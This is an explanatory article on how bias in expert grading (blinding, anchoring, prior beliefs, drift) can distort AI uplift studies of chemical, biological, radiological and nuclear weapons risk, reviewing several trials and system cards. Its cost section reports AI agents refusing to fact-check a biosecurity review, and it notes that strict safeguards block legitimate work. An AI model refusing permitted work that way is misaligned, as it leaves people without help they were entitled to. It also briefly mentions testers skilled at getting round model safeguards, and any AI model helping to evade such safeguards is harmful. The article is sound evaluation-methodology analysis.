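# Blinding, anchoring and prior beliefs in expert grading of AI weapons evaluations

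## How experts grade AI answers about weapons and where bias enters

Before releasing a powerful AI model, many developers test whether it could help someone build a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon. Some tests are multiple-choice quizzes, which a computer can mark. Others ask for an open answer or a whole plan, which is scored by graders, specialists in fields such as microbiology, radiation or terrorist tactics. Graders work from a rubric, a written set of criteria with a point scale, and their scores help the developer decide whether to release the model, add safeguards first or hold it back.

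Many of these tests are uplift studies, in which some people can use an AI model and others have only ordinary tools such as internet search. Everyone does the same task, and researchers compare what they produce. An answer's condition is the circumstances in which it was produced, such as with AI access, with internet only or by a particular model. Because an uplift study measures the difference between conditions, anything that leads graders to treat the conditions differently directly biases the result.

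### Why the tests need human graders

Nobody can test a weapon plan by carrying it out, so graders have to forecast whether it would work. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) describe a large uplift study by researchers at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. They call their graders' estimates of feasibility "necessarily projective rather than empirically grounded". No later event shows whether the forecasts were right, so a biased panel can't use outcomes to correct its grading.

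Open-ended questions also have no single correct answer, since two different plans can both be sound. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, that free-response questions make scoring more subjective. Overly rigid criteria, such as refusing to accept alternative units, can lower a capable model's score. Multiple-choice questions would avoid the problem, but their results may correlate poorly with open-ended performance.

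Another criterion is actionability, or how far someone could carry out an answer as written. A plan can be factually correct and still omit a crucial step. Gupta and colleagues have graders score accuracy and completeness separately, and their instructions on completeness leave a good deal to the grader's judgement. Because the plan writers were short of time, graders are instructed not to penalise bare bullet points if they are "relatively certain" that the writer could have supplied more detail, although a missing crucial step does lower the score. Graders therefore have to judge what an unseen writer knew, and a guess about whether that writer had AI help could easily bias this judgement.

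Hacking tests are simpler to mark because a model either breaks into the practice network or fails to. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two models solved the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run and an earlier model never did. Smaller hacking puzzles are "easy to grade automatically", according to a speaker in the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*.

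### One grading job from start to finish

**Writing the rubric.** Someone first has to decide what to score and how much each item counts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial comparing the help novices got from a new model, Beam, and from an existing one. Its rubric has 14 pass/fail indicators, each weighted by importance to the plan's overall success. Gupta and colleagues instead use 11-point scales for accuracy and completeness, and ask graders to estimate, from 0 to 100 percent, how likely each stage and the whole plan are to succeed.

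Prior beliefs can already enter here, meaning what a specialist thought before reading anything about, for instance, how hard such weapons are to make or how much a chatbot can help. The rubric's weights reflect its writers' view of which steps are hard. A percentage estimate leaves more room for each grader's own view than a pass/fail indicator does.

**Recruiting and training graders.** The Amazon study used 67 specialists. Technical graders had an advanced or completed doctorate in the relevant science, specific weapons expertise, or decades of work around nuclear reactors. Operational graders, who judged questions such as whether security forces would stop the plot, had academic expertise in terrorism or organised crime, or typically ten or more years in military, intelligence or police work. People with these backgrounds have the knowledge to grade the answers, but they also bring firm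 opinions.

Organisers can train new graders on a calibration set of answers with agreed scores, then use the same answers to check them later. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends calibration sessions and continued monitoring of graders. Calibration pulls graders towards the judgements of whoever agreed the scores, so it can reduce individual graders' errors but also spread any error in the agreed scores to the whole group.

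Blinding means hiding the study condition or the model's identity from the grader. In the Amazon study, every participant filled in the same structured form, in the first person and the future tense. Facilitators then removed phrases that gave away the condition, such as "the LLM told me", and the plans were checked again before grading. The *Principles and Guidelines* add that organisers should strip metadata, shuffle the order of the answers and use graders with no other part in the study.

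Blinding removes the source label, meaning any statement to the grader about who or what wrote the answer. Graders can still guess the source, because the answer's original vocabulary, length and layout may remain. Bias from a known or guessed source occurs when a grader scores the same text differently because of a belief about its author. To detect it, organisers can mix in control responses, which are answers of known origin or quality used for comparison. A low mark for an answer already known to be good is evidence of a problem with the grader's scoring.

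Each plan in the Amazon study received between four and six ratings, at least two from technical graders and two from operational ones. Technical graders had to judge each stage as if every earlier stage had succeeded, however badly they had scored it. The stated reason was to keep the data analysis coherent. The rule also works against anchoring, the pull of an earlier number or first impression on a later judgment, to the extent that graders can set aside a score they have just given. A polished opening paragraph can also anchor a grader.

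Grading many plans can cause fatigue. The 67 graders shared roughly 700 plans, each rated at least four times, so each grader scored about 40 plans on average, and each plan had several stages to score. A tired grader may read less closely and rely on general impressions. A grader's standard may also change along the way, which is called drift. Drift can happen without fatigue, because a grader who has learned what a typical plan looks like may become harder or easier to impress.

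**Resolving disagreement.** When two graders differed by at least three points on an 11-point scale, or by at least 30 percentage points on a likelihood, the organisers brought in another specialist. They then averaged the ratings. Other studies may use a vote or a discussion. McCaslin and colleagues point out that a majority vote can suppress legitimate dissent, while a single arbiter can have undue influence.

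None of these procedures catches an error that the graders share. If both graders take 0.4 points off every plan that sounds like a chatbot wrote it, their scores match and nobody calls an adjudicator. High inter-rater agreement, which means that independent graders give the same answers similar scores, doesn't rule out a shared error either.

**Comparing the result with a threshold.** The Amazon study used relative and absolute thresholds, which bias affects differently. For the relative one, AI access had to raise a score by a statistically significant amount and by at least a tenth of the scale's range (one point on an 11-point scale). The gain had to appear both when people wrote plans with AI from the start and when they used AI to revise existing plans. For one of the absolute thresholds, the researchers compared the graders' average estimates of success with how often real plots had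 succeeded.

### A simple model of a score

It helps to write a score as a sum, with every term in points on the rubric's scale:

*score = quality of the answer + grader's severity + bias tied to the condition + drift + chance error*

Quality is the score an answer would get from a grader who applied the rubric perfectly. Severity is a grader's steady tendency to score lower than other graders, so its term in this sum is negative for a severe grader and positive for a lenient one. The bias tied to the condition is differential bias, an error that affects one condition more than another. Drift depends on when the grader scored the answer, and chance error is whatever remains.

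In this example with invented numbers, ten people make plans using only the internet, ten make plans with AI, and experts grade each plan from 0 to 10. The true average is 4.0 for the internet-only plans and 4.5 for the AI-assisted ones. The developer treats any plan scoring 6 or more as dangerous, and three of the AI-assisted plans truly deserve such a score.

| What the graders do | Internet-only average | AI-assisted average | Difference | AI-assisted plans at 6 or more |
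|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make no error | 4.0 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Mark AI-assisted plans down by 0.4 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 0.1 | 1 of 10 |
| Mark AI-assisted plans up by 0.4 | 4.0 | 4.9 | 0.9 | 3 of 10 |
| Mark every plan down by 1 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 1 of 10 |

The true scores of the AI-assisted plans are 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6 and 7. Marking down suspected AI work by 0.4 points hides most of the real effect. Harsh grading that takes a full point off every plan doesn't change the measured effect, because both averages fall equally, but it cuts the number of plans over the fixed line from three to one. A trial with harsh graders can therefore measure uplift correctly but understate how many plans are dangerous.

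In the Amazon study's biological results, the verdict depended on which panel's figure counted. Technical graders put the average chance of mass casualties from AI-assisted plans at 2.6 percent, and operational graders put it at 19.6 percent. The study's rule was to use the lower figure, so the result fell below the 4 percent threshold. The gap may reflect differences in the graders' knowledge rather than their severity.

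The table assumes that graders spot every AI-assisted plan and never suspect the others. Real graders guess less accurately. If they suspect 70 percent of the AI-assisted plans and 20 percent of the internet-only plans, the 0.4 markdown distorts the comparison by 0.4 × (0.7 − 0.2) = 0.2, and the trial shows a difference of 0.3. If they suspect both kinds equally often, the markdown lowers both average scores equally, as ordinary severity would, and the distortion disappears. Imperfect blinding can therefore still reduce the distortion if it brings the two rates closer together.

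Severity cancels only if each grader reads a similar mix of both conditions. If a grader who marks one point too low reads all the AI-assisted plans and an accurate grader reads all the internet-only plans, a true advantage of 0.5 becomes a deficit of 0.5. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, make the same point about AI models, where two of equal quality can get different ratings because one grader is harsher. They also count harsher marks for machine-written output as a form of severity. In the model above, that is differential bias, which remains even when every grader reads both conditions.

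Grading order can bias the comparison in much the same way. If graders read the internet-only plans in the morning and the AI-assisted ones in the afternoon, and they grade 0.3 points more strictly in the afternoon, the true difference of 0.5 will be measured as 0.2. Shuffling the plans spreads this drift over both conditions. Averaging more ratings reduces chance error, but not a markdown that all the graders share. If a single rating is typically off by 1.5 points by chance, the average of four independent ratings is typically off by 0.75.

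Some of the four biases can contribute to more than one term of the sum. Guessing a plan's source produces differential bias almost by definition, and fatigue mostly produces drift. Prior belief can produce either severity or differential bias. A specialist who thinks no amateur could ever succeed will mark everybody low, while one who thinks chatbots only produce plausible nonsense will mark down the plans that look like a chatbot's work. Anchoring may only add noise, but if AI-assisted plans tend to make a better first impression, it favours them.

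Specialists in educational testing have long used a more careful version of this sum, the many-facet Rasch model. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), the model subtracts the criterion's difficulty and the grader's severity from the person's ability, and uses the result to predict the odds of one score rather than the score just below it. The usual version gives each grader one fixed severity. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) calls that assumption potentially unrealistic where graders treat some subjects differently, which is the differential bias term above. It also questions the assumption that severity stays the same through a sequence of ratings, which corresponds to the drift term.

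### What the errors cost

Grader bias can make a model look less dangerous or more dangerous than it is. The Amazon study, for example, required a one-point gain. If graders mark AI-assisted work down by 0.4 points, a true gain of 1.2 becomes 0.8, and the developer sees no material uplift. If they mark it up by 0.4, a true gain of 0.7 becomes 1.1 and meets the requirement. Mark-ups are quite plausible because, as the *Principles and Guidelines* warn, AI can raise scores through "superficial fluency or verbosity", and a grader who already fears the technology may read competence into a vague passage.

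If the error hides a danger, the developer may release a model without the protections it needs. Gupta and colleagues found material uplift in one of their four domains, the radiological. The developer then added training data aimed at the problem, updated its content moderation and tested again until the model fell below the thresholds. If the graders had marked the model's answers down far enough, the developer would have had no apparent reason to make these changes. Such an error does the most harm when a developer publishes a model's weights, the files that let others run and modify it, because such a release is often irreversible, as McCaslin and colleagues note.

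A false alarm in grading leads to delay, or to safeguards that block legitimate work. Strict safeguards already block some legitimate work in biosecurity. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, recounts asking AI agents to check the facts in a review of the field. Nearly every model he tried ended up refusing, and he went back to proofreading by hand. Nothing suggests that a grading error caused those refusals, but a false alarm would lead to more of them.

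Retesting may not reveal a false alarm. If the first result was wrongly high and the second, after new safeguards, is lower, the developer will naturally credit the safeguards. A dangerous model that wrongly scores below the threshold may not be retested at all, since nobody has a reason to test it again.

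## Uplift trials in which experts scored attack plans

Five trials published between 2024 and 2026 show how organisers grade in practice. In four of them, specialists scored written answers or plans. The other took place in a laboratory, where most of the results came from instruments. It is a useful comparison because knowing who grew the cells does not affect a cell counter's reading.

### Two early trials

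OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 biologists who had doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Everyone worked alone on five written tasks covering successive stages of making a biological threat.

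Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote a rubric with detailed criteria for scoring accuracy, completeness and innovation, each from 1 to 10. One Gryphon specialist, with a doctorate in virology and more than ten years' experience, scored the answers without seeing which condition they came from. A second outside specialist confirmed the scores. An autograder, a language model that scores answers against a rubric, then checked them again.

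The same person was the first to grade every answer, about 500 in all from 100 participants doing five tasks each. A single grader's severity cancels out when groups are compared, but if this person held any beliefs about AI-assisted work, there was no other first-round grader to balance them. Confirming a score is also a weaker check than grading the answer afresh, because the second specialist may anchor on the first score. OpenAI does not report how often either check changed a score.

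Access to GPT-4 raised accuracy by an average of 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students, and completeness by 0.82 and 0.41. None of these differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons, although a test of total accuracy alone would have been. A grading bias of a few tenths of a point could create or hide the students' entire gain.

Answers from people with GPT-4 tended to be longer and to contain more relevant details. OpenAI could not tell whether these answers were really more complete or whether the participants had simply written more down. People searching the web may leave out details they found and thought important, while a model tends to produce long text that already includes many such details. Blinding does not solve this problem, because even a perfect grader would give the longer answer a higher completeness score. The Amazon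 study's instruction not to penalize bare bullet points was one way to reduce it.

Length may also have weakened the blinding. The experts used a research-only version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, and its answers differed in style from those of the public version the students used. In one example, it listed 18 items where the public version listed 10, and it gave more statistics. If participants copied from these answers, the grader could have guessed the condition more easily for experts than for students. This could have contributed to the experts' larger gain in accuracy. The simpler explanation is that an unrestricted model helps more, but OpenAI reports no measure of the grader's guessing that would distinguish the two.

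The accuracy rubric offers some protection against fluent padding, because a participant who missed a preliminary step earned nothing for more advanced steps in the same category, however well the answer described them. But if a grader wrongly fails a preliminary step, the participant also loses any points they would have earned for the more advanced steps.

In the other early trial, a much larger panel scored whole attack plans written by teams. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest) reports this study, which the American research organisation RAND ran in 2023 and published in 2024. Twelve teams of three had seven weeks to plan a biological attack in one of four scenarios. For each scenario, one team had only the internet and two also had a language model. RAND added three more teams, all with a model, to test the effect of different backgrounds,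 which brought the total to 15 plans.

Four biology experts and four security experts scored the plans from 1 (entirely unworkable) to 9 (flawless). RAND combined the biology and security scores into a "viability" score by taking their geometric mean (the square root of their product), reasoning that an attack needs both parts to work. A plan that scores 3 on both gets 3.0, while a plan that scores 5 on one and 1 on the other gets only 2.2.

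The formula also gives more weight to grading errors on a plan's weaker side. One team with a language model received 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, which gives a viability of 2.37. An extra half point from the biology graders would have raised that to 2.81, compared with 2.50 for an extra half point from the security graders. A small bias among the biology graders would therefore have changed this plan's viability more than three times as much as the same bias among the security graders.

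Among the 12 main teams, those with a language model averaged 3.30 and those with only the internet averaged 3.52. The difference of 0.22 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64), and Mouton and colleagues estimate that their sample could have detected only a difference of about one point. There were four internet-only plans, so marking one of them a point too low would have moved the gap by 0.25, more than the measured difference.

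Mouton and colleagues do not state whether the graders knew which teams had a language model. Their notes list two graders who worked at RAND and two with ties to Gryphon Scientific, the same two organisations that the 45 people on the planning teams came from. Half the panel could therefore have recognised a colleague's approach or heard who had which tools. There is no sign that this happened, but readers have no grounds for treating the scores as blinded.

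RAND's graders discussed their scores using the Delphi method, in which experts give their own judgement, hear the others' reasons and then judge again. Each grader scored the plans before a two-day meeting, where whoever had given a plan the lowest score spoke first, then whoever had given the highest, and then the rest added anything new. Everyone then submitted a final score, and only these scores counted.

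This procedure can correct a grader who has misread a plan, but it also means the scores are no longer independent. Eight scores given after a discussion contain less information than eight given separately, and close agreement may only mean that some graders persuaded the others. Mouton and colleagues give no agreement statistic, but they say that the graders generally agreed from the start and changed their scores only modestly.

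Scores fell by an average of more than 0.50 points after the graders met, over twice the difference between the conditions that the trial was trying to measure. Hearing the harshest grader first may have contributed, though the trial did not test other speaking orders. An equal drop in both conditions would not affect the comparison, but RAND published no first-round scores by condition, so readers cannot check whether the drop was equal.

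The highest viability score of the 15 plans, 5.24, went to a plan graded without the meeting. Its team, which was skilled at getting round models' safeguards, finished late, and only four graders scored the plan. The meeting lowered the other plans' scores by half a point on average. The same reduction would have put this plan below the next best, which scored 5.11.

### The Amazon study

Gupta and colleagues hid the condition from all their graders and had far more plans to compare. They report 527 participants, although the group sizes they list add up to 531. The participants were novices, most with a little relevant coursework, and each worked in one of four domains: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear. Everyone in a domain planned for the same scenario, with the same target and budget.

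The trial had three groups of roughly equal size. The control group made plans using only the internet, and the treatment group had the model from the start. The crossover group planned for six hours with only the internet, then returned on another day and spent four hours revising the same plans with the model. Comparing the treatment group's plans with the first-day internet-only plans from the control and crossover groups shows how much the model helps people write a new plan. Comparing the crossover group's plans before and after revision shows how much it helps them improve an existing one.

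The chemical and biological domains had 12 technical graders each, the radiological and nuclear domains had 11 each (largely the same people), and 32 operational graders worked across the domains. An extra grader was added when two graders' scores differed by 3 points or 30 percentage points, a large gap compared with the effect of interest. Two graders could differ by 2 points, twice the gain that counted as material uplift, without triggering another review. The paper also does not state whether the extra grader saw the earlier scores, which could have anchored the new score.

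Besides using the fixed form and removing telltale phrases, the organisers hid the model's name behind the alias "FarSite", which kept participants from judging it by its maker's reputation. The alias did less to blind the graders, because a stray mention of FarSite would still have revealed that the writer had AI help. Participants also saw a sample plan that showed the expected level of detail. The sample and the form probably removed many differences in layout and voice that might otherwise have distinguished a person's notes from a chatbot's answer.

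The facilitators who removed the telltale phrases almost certainly knew each plan's condition, which weakens the blinding. They checked in with participants during the sessions and fixed their technical problems, and on the second day every participant had the model. In the same review, they also checked the plans for completeness. A facilitator who expected AI-assisted plans to be thorough might have queried a gap in one of them and let a similar gap pass in an unassisted plan. Gupta and colleagues do not report how many changes the facilitators made in each condition, or whether the people who ran the further check knew the condition. Using editors who did not know the condition, and logging every change, would have removed most of this doubt.

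A grader might also have recognised a revised plan as a second version. Any two plans would overlap somewhat because they shared a scenario, but two versions by the same person probably also shared whole sentences. A grader who noticed this could infer that one of the two came from the second day. The paper does not describe how the organisers divided the plans among the graders, so the size of the risk is uncertain.

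If the organisers assigned two of the 12 biology technical graders to each plan at random, the chance that neither of the first version's graders also received the second version would be 10/12 × 9/11, or 68 percent. In the other 32 percent of cases, at least one technical grader would have read both versions. For the 45 crossover participants in biology, that is roughly 14 pairs of plans, not counting any overlap among the operational graders.

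If different graders had scored the two versions in each pair, differences in their severity would no longer have cancelled out within the pair. An organiser can reduce this problem by giving each grader equal numbers of each version, but then needs more plans or ratings to get an equally precise result.

The revision comparison has another problem, which blinding cannot fix. Crossover participants had the model on the second day, but they also had four more hours. No group revised its plans without the model, so some of the improvement could come from the extra time. The additional requirement of a gain in newly written plans guards against this.

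Gupta and colleagues describe the evaluation as double-blind, but participants knew whether they were using a model. The researchers took steps to hide the condition from the graders but report no test of whether the graders could still guess it. Without the rates at which graders suspected AI in each condition, readers cannot calculate how far a prejudice for or against it would have shifted the results. The paper also gives no agreement statistic and does not say how often the extra graders were needed.

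The study found material uplift for radiological plans. Chemical plans improved on some operational measures after revision but showed no technical uplift, and neither the biological nor the nuclear plans met the threshold for uplift. The rule for declaring uplift also included a statistical correction for multiple comparisons, and it made false positives less likely but missed effects more likely. If graders marked down work they suspected was AI-assisted, that too would have made a finding of uplift less likely. OpenAI had warned in 2024 that ordinary significance tests aim to avoid false positives, while a false negative may be much more harmful in this field.

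In at least one domain, scores for new plans and revised plans showed statistically significant changes in opposite directions. A uniform penalty for AI-assisted work would lower scores in both comparisons, so it could not produce this pattern by itself. The extra four hours could have raised scores for the revised plans while something else, such as poor advice from the model or graders marking them down, lowered scores for the new ones. The published results do not show which explanation is correct.

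One of the study's measures was much less protected against grader bias than the rest. Specialists rated whether the model's instruction reached the level of an expert teacher. The share rated at expert level or above was 69 percent in the chemical domain, 68 percent in the radiological, 26 percent in the nuclear and 19 percent in the biological. The paper describes these in one place as ratings of plans and in another as ratings of conversations. If specialists read the conversations, they must have known that a model was involved. Either way, no internet-only work received the same rating, so the percentages cannot show what AI added, and a general tendency among specialists to be impressed or unimpressed by chatbots would raise or lower them.

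The likelihood estimates also raise doubts about how well anyone can forecast such events. For chemical plans made with AI, the technical graders put the average chances of releasing the weapon and of causing mass casualties both at 11 percent. Together, these estimates imply that nearly every release would hurt at least a hundred people. In the historical records that Gupta and colleagues used for their thresholds, 214 of 387 chemical plots led to a release and 11 caused that many casualties, about one for every twenty releases.

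The participants were all aiming for mass casualties, which explains some of the gap, but the same 11 percent fell far below the study's 55 percent threshold for release and well above its 3 percent threshold for mass casualties. The mixed verdict may reflect how specialists use percentages as much as the quality of the plans. Operational graders gave higher figures than technical graders in this domain, but their estimates for release (23 percent) and mass casualties (19 percent) were also close together. Blinding guards against bias in comparisons between conditions, but it doesn't correct bias in estimates like these, which the study compares directly with the historical record.

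### One grader in the Beam trial

Smaller trials often cannot afford large panels of expert graders. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, which the developer Reflection published in November 2026, describes a trial with 20 participants. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, another model with openly available weights. They had five hours to write a laboratory plan for recreating a dangerous virus, with their assigned model as their only source. No group used only the internet, so the trial could show which model helped more but not whether either helped more than a search engine.

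Outside specialists and Nemesys Insights, the firm that had worked with Amazon, built the rubric, and one specialist applied it to all 20 plans. Weighted pass/fail indicators made up 80 percent of the final score, and the rest depended on how far the plan got through the sequence of stages without failing. The specialists and Nemesys left out several key indicators because a complete rubric would itself have been a hazard, so a high score does not mean that a plan had everything it needed.

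Aliases hid the models' names from the participants, but Reflection does not state whether the grader knew which model had produced which plan. This omission matters more than usual because the developer had an interest in how its own model compared, and no second grader checked the scores.

The Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but both medians were zero because eight of the ten Kimi K3 participants and nine of the ten Beam participants scored zero. One Kimi K3 participant scored 56, about 85 percent of that group's total. Without that person, the group's average would have been about 1.1. The difference between the models therefore depends on how one specialist scored three plans, and mostly on the plan that received 56.

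Even with pass/fail indicators, the grader has to decide whether a vague sentence meets the criterion. A strict grader could turn several borderline passes into zeros, and because most scores were already zero, nobody could tell whether strict grading or poor plans were responsible. Reflection calls the trial one piece of evidence among several and acknowledges that the result is not statistically significant. It concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift, but the trial had no internet-only group, so it cannot establish this by comparison. The conclusion depends on the very low scores, which in turn depend on the grader's standard.

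### A trial with results from the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people carried out laboratory work instead of only planning it. The researchers' organisation, Active Site, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory in the summer of 2025. The five tasks, such as measuring liquids accurately and keeping cells alive, resembled the steps of making a virus but involved no dangerous pathogen. Seventy-seven participants had language models and the internet, and 76 had only the internet.

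Laboratory instruments measured most of the outcomes, so fluent writing could not improve those results. In cell culture, for example, an automatic counter recorded how many cells a participant had grown and what share of them were alive, and passing required set figures three times in a row. Two tasks still involved some judgement, with staff verifying data or analysis that participants had submitted themselves.

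Hong and colleagues call the trial "investigator-blinded". The term covered the investigators, the statistician, the data analysts and the study staff, apart from two coordinators. The participants knew whether they had a language model, as they had to. The blinding worked through a chain of separate identities:

1. Each participant had a nickname for everyday use in the laboratory and a secret code used only for submitting samples.
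2. The two coordinators who knew the conditions collected the samples. They had no part in designing the study, assessing the outcomes or analysing the data.
3. Samples from both groups went into mixed batches before assessment, so that their time of arrival gave nothing away.

The two groups worked in separate spaces, and a member of staff might have figured out which room belonged to which group. But because of the secret codes, knowing a participant's group did not reveal which sample was theirs. Written plans are harder to blind than cell samples because their wording may show signs of a chatbot's style.

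This blinding also guarded against bias in setting the pass marks. After the laboratory work had ended but before anyone unblinded the data, the researchers lowered the pass mark for one task to a fifth of its original value, because practical limits had made the original unfair. If the researchers had known which results came from which condition, readers could reasonably have wondered whether they chose the new mark to produce a particular result. Blinding also helps when graders of attack plans decide halfway through how to interpret an unclear criterion, since they may be tempted to choose the interpretation that favours a particular result.

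A blinded committee of three also used attendance logs and task completion times to decide who had attended enough sessions to count in a secondary analysis. It did not grade the work, but its decisions had some effect on the findings. Among all participants, 68.8 percent of those with language models and 55.3 percent of those without passed the cell culture task, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). Among the 128 who met the attendance rule, the figures were 79.7 and 62.5 percent, a significant difference (p = 0.025).

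The groups hardly differed on the main outcome, which was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with language models succeeded (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that language models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also tended to get further through the steps of each task. That finding is a little less secure than the instrument readings, because the earliest step relied on participants' own reports that they had started.

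The trial checked expert forecasts against actual results, which never happens with attack plans. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the language model group would complete the core tasks. Both figures were far too high, and the predicted gap did not appear. Forecasting a group's success rate differs from grading an individual plan, so the size of the error can't be applied directly to plan scores. But the error is a reason to be cautious about likelihood scores that no experiment can check.

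Laboratory measurement cannot replace the grading of plans. Hong and colleagues left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and nobody can safely run an experiment on avoiding the police or attacking a crowd. The trial also needed eight weeks and a fully equipped laboratory. It does show that blinding is much easier when assessing a physical sample, but its coded identities and mixed batches would work equally well for written plans.

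The table sets out how the five trials handled grading. None of them reports how closely its graders agreed.

| Trial | Graders per item | Blinding | Independence of scores | Agreement statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | One specialist, a second to confirm, and an autograder | Graders did not see the condition; test of guessing not reported | Second specialist confirmed the first one's scores | Not reported |
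| Mouton and colleagues, 2024 | Eight; four for one late plan | Not reported | Separate first scores, then discussion and final scores | Not reported |
| Gupta and colleagues, 2026 | Four to six | Graders did not see the condition; test of guessing not reported | Separate scores; whether extra graders saw earlier ones not reported | Not reported |
| *Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026 | One | Participants did not know the model; grader's knowledge not reported | Only one score | Not possible with one grader |
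| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | Mostly instruments; number of staff checking submitted data not reported | Assessors did not know the condition; participants did | Not applicable to instruments; not reported for staff checks | Not reported for staff checks |

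## What developers' reports and red-team panels disclose about grading

Large trials are too slow and expensive to repeat for every new model. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues cost $1.9 million, and a trial on that scale takes a team of four more than a year, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Developers therefore also use quicker methods. Sometimes specialists score answers that a model wrote by itself. In expert red-teaming, specialists question the model, try to get dangerous help from it, and report how useful that help was.

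An organiser can blind the graders of written answers by mixing in answers from people. Red-teaming leaves far less room for blinding.

### What organisers can hide from a red-teamer

An expert who questions a model through a chat window knows that a machine is replying, because the expert has agreed to test an AI model and long answers arrive within seconds. The expert's general opinion of chatbots can therefore affect the verdict. An organiser could guard against this by secretly having a human specialist write the replies in some sessions, but the model's replies would then have to arrive just as slowly and read much like the specialist's.

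An expert's prior opinion of how dangerous a model is can affect the evidence as well as the grade, because the same person chooses the questions and judges the answers. A sceptic may stop after two weak replies, while someone who expects danger may rephrase the question until the model gives a better one. Both could report honestly on what they saw and still disagree about the same model. Requiring a minimum number of attempts on each topic would reduce this disagreement.

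Organisers can still hide the model's name and version. If an expert tests an old and a new version under neutral labels and in random order, a belief that newer models are more capable can't bias the comparison. Organisers can also withhold earlier results, since an expert who hears that other testers found the model harmless may anchor on their view. These measures reduce bias much more in comparisons between two models than in verdicts on a single model, such as a finding that it falls short of a danger threshold.

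Safeguards are harder to hide because refusals reveal them. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an outside assessment of several variants of one OpenAI model, which differed only in their safeguards. On one set of dangerous requests, the variants with full safeguards refused every time. An early variant with some safeguards switched off refused 2.1 percent, and a variant with no biological safeguards refused none.

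An expert would recognise the full safeguards almost at once, but the other two variants would be hard to tell apart. If every request had a 2.1 percent chance of refusal, about 65 percent of 20-request sessions would contain no refusals.

SecureBio also had its virology experts question the variants by hand, to test what the model knew and whether it would answer high-risk questions. It delivered preliminary findings four days after getting access and its final report two weeks later. Refusals are easy to count on that schedule, but it leaves little time to recruit a second panel or train graders.

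Organisers could also divide the work, so that one expert questions the model and another grades the answers as plain text, mixed with answers written by people. The grader would lose the chance to ask follow-up questions, and the writing might still reveal its source. But a grader's low opinion of chatbots would no longer automatically affect every score.

### Small panels in recent system cards

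Developers publish many of these results in system cards, which are reports on a model's tests and safeguards. In *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, Turner (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of an exercise from November 2026. OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to use a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards and try to get sensitive, non-public information about biological threats. The experts used short, open-ended prompts to imitate an adversary without specialist knowledge who was looking for ideas. They concluded that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation".

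The account that Turner quotes gives the number of experts, their field and one overall verdict. It includes no rubric, score or indication of whether the two experts reached their view separately. OpenAI explains that publishing specific findings "could itself pose a safety risk". That is a good reason to withhold the model's ideas, but OpenAI could report whether the experts agreed without revealing those ideas.

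The experts also judged novelty by what they already knew. They found that the model struggled to produce creative or novel scenarios, but an idea familiar to a leading specialist may be new to the unskilled adversary they were imitating.

The same system card includes Bio-Probe, a test that avoids this problem. The model estimates how likely an already completed experiment is to support a hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so it can check the estimates against those results instead of asking an expert how plausible the estimates sound.

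Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model reaches the lower one if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and the higher one if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model had reached only the lower threshold. It had called its judgement about the earlier Mythos 5 "much less clear" than for previous models.

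A small grading error could decide such a close case. The higher threshold also makes prior beliefs a particular problem, because the people best qualified to judge whether a model can replace a rare expert are themselves such experts, and they may have firm views on how replaceable they are.

Anthropic has also run uplift studies. Its 2025 report on Claude 4 described a controlled trial of how much AI helps people plan and acquire biological weapons. McCaslin and colleagues say such tests can be valuable, but may be less so if outsiders cannot scrutinise the method.

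Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. They cite an Anthropic report as an example of results published without key details of method because of safety concerns. One interviewee said that with model cards it is "often very difficult to know what was actually done", including whether participants had a day or a week, and whether they took a multiple-choice exam or did an intensive planning exercise. Without these details, readers can't judge how much discretion the graders had.

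A later Anthropic trial measured how much its models helped people with virology. According to *Section 2*, a set of unofficial notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, participants who used that model averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those who used Claude Opus 4.6. Average scores ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for "agentic Mythos Preview", presumably the model working without a participant.

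If so, the largest gap in the trial, 0.41, is between people's writing and text written entirely by a model. Graders would recognise the model's text more easily than a plan by a person who had used the model for advice, so any shared prejudice for or against AI writing would distort this comparison most.

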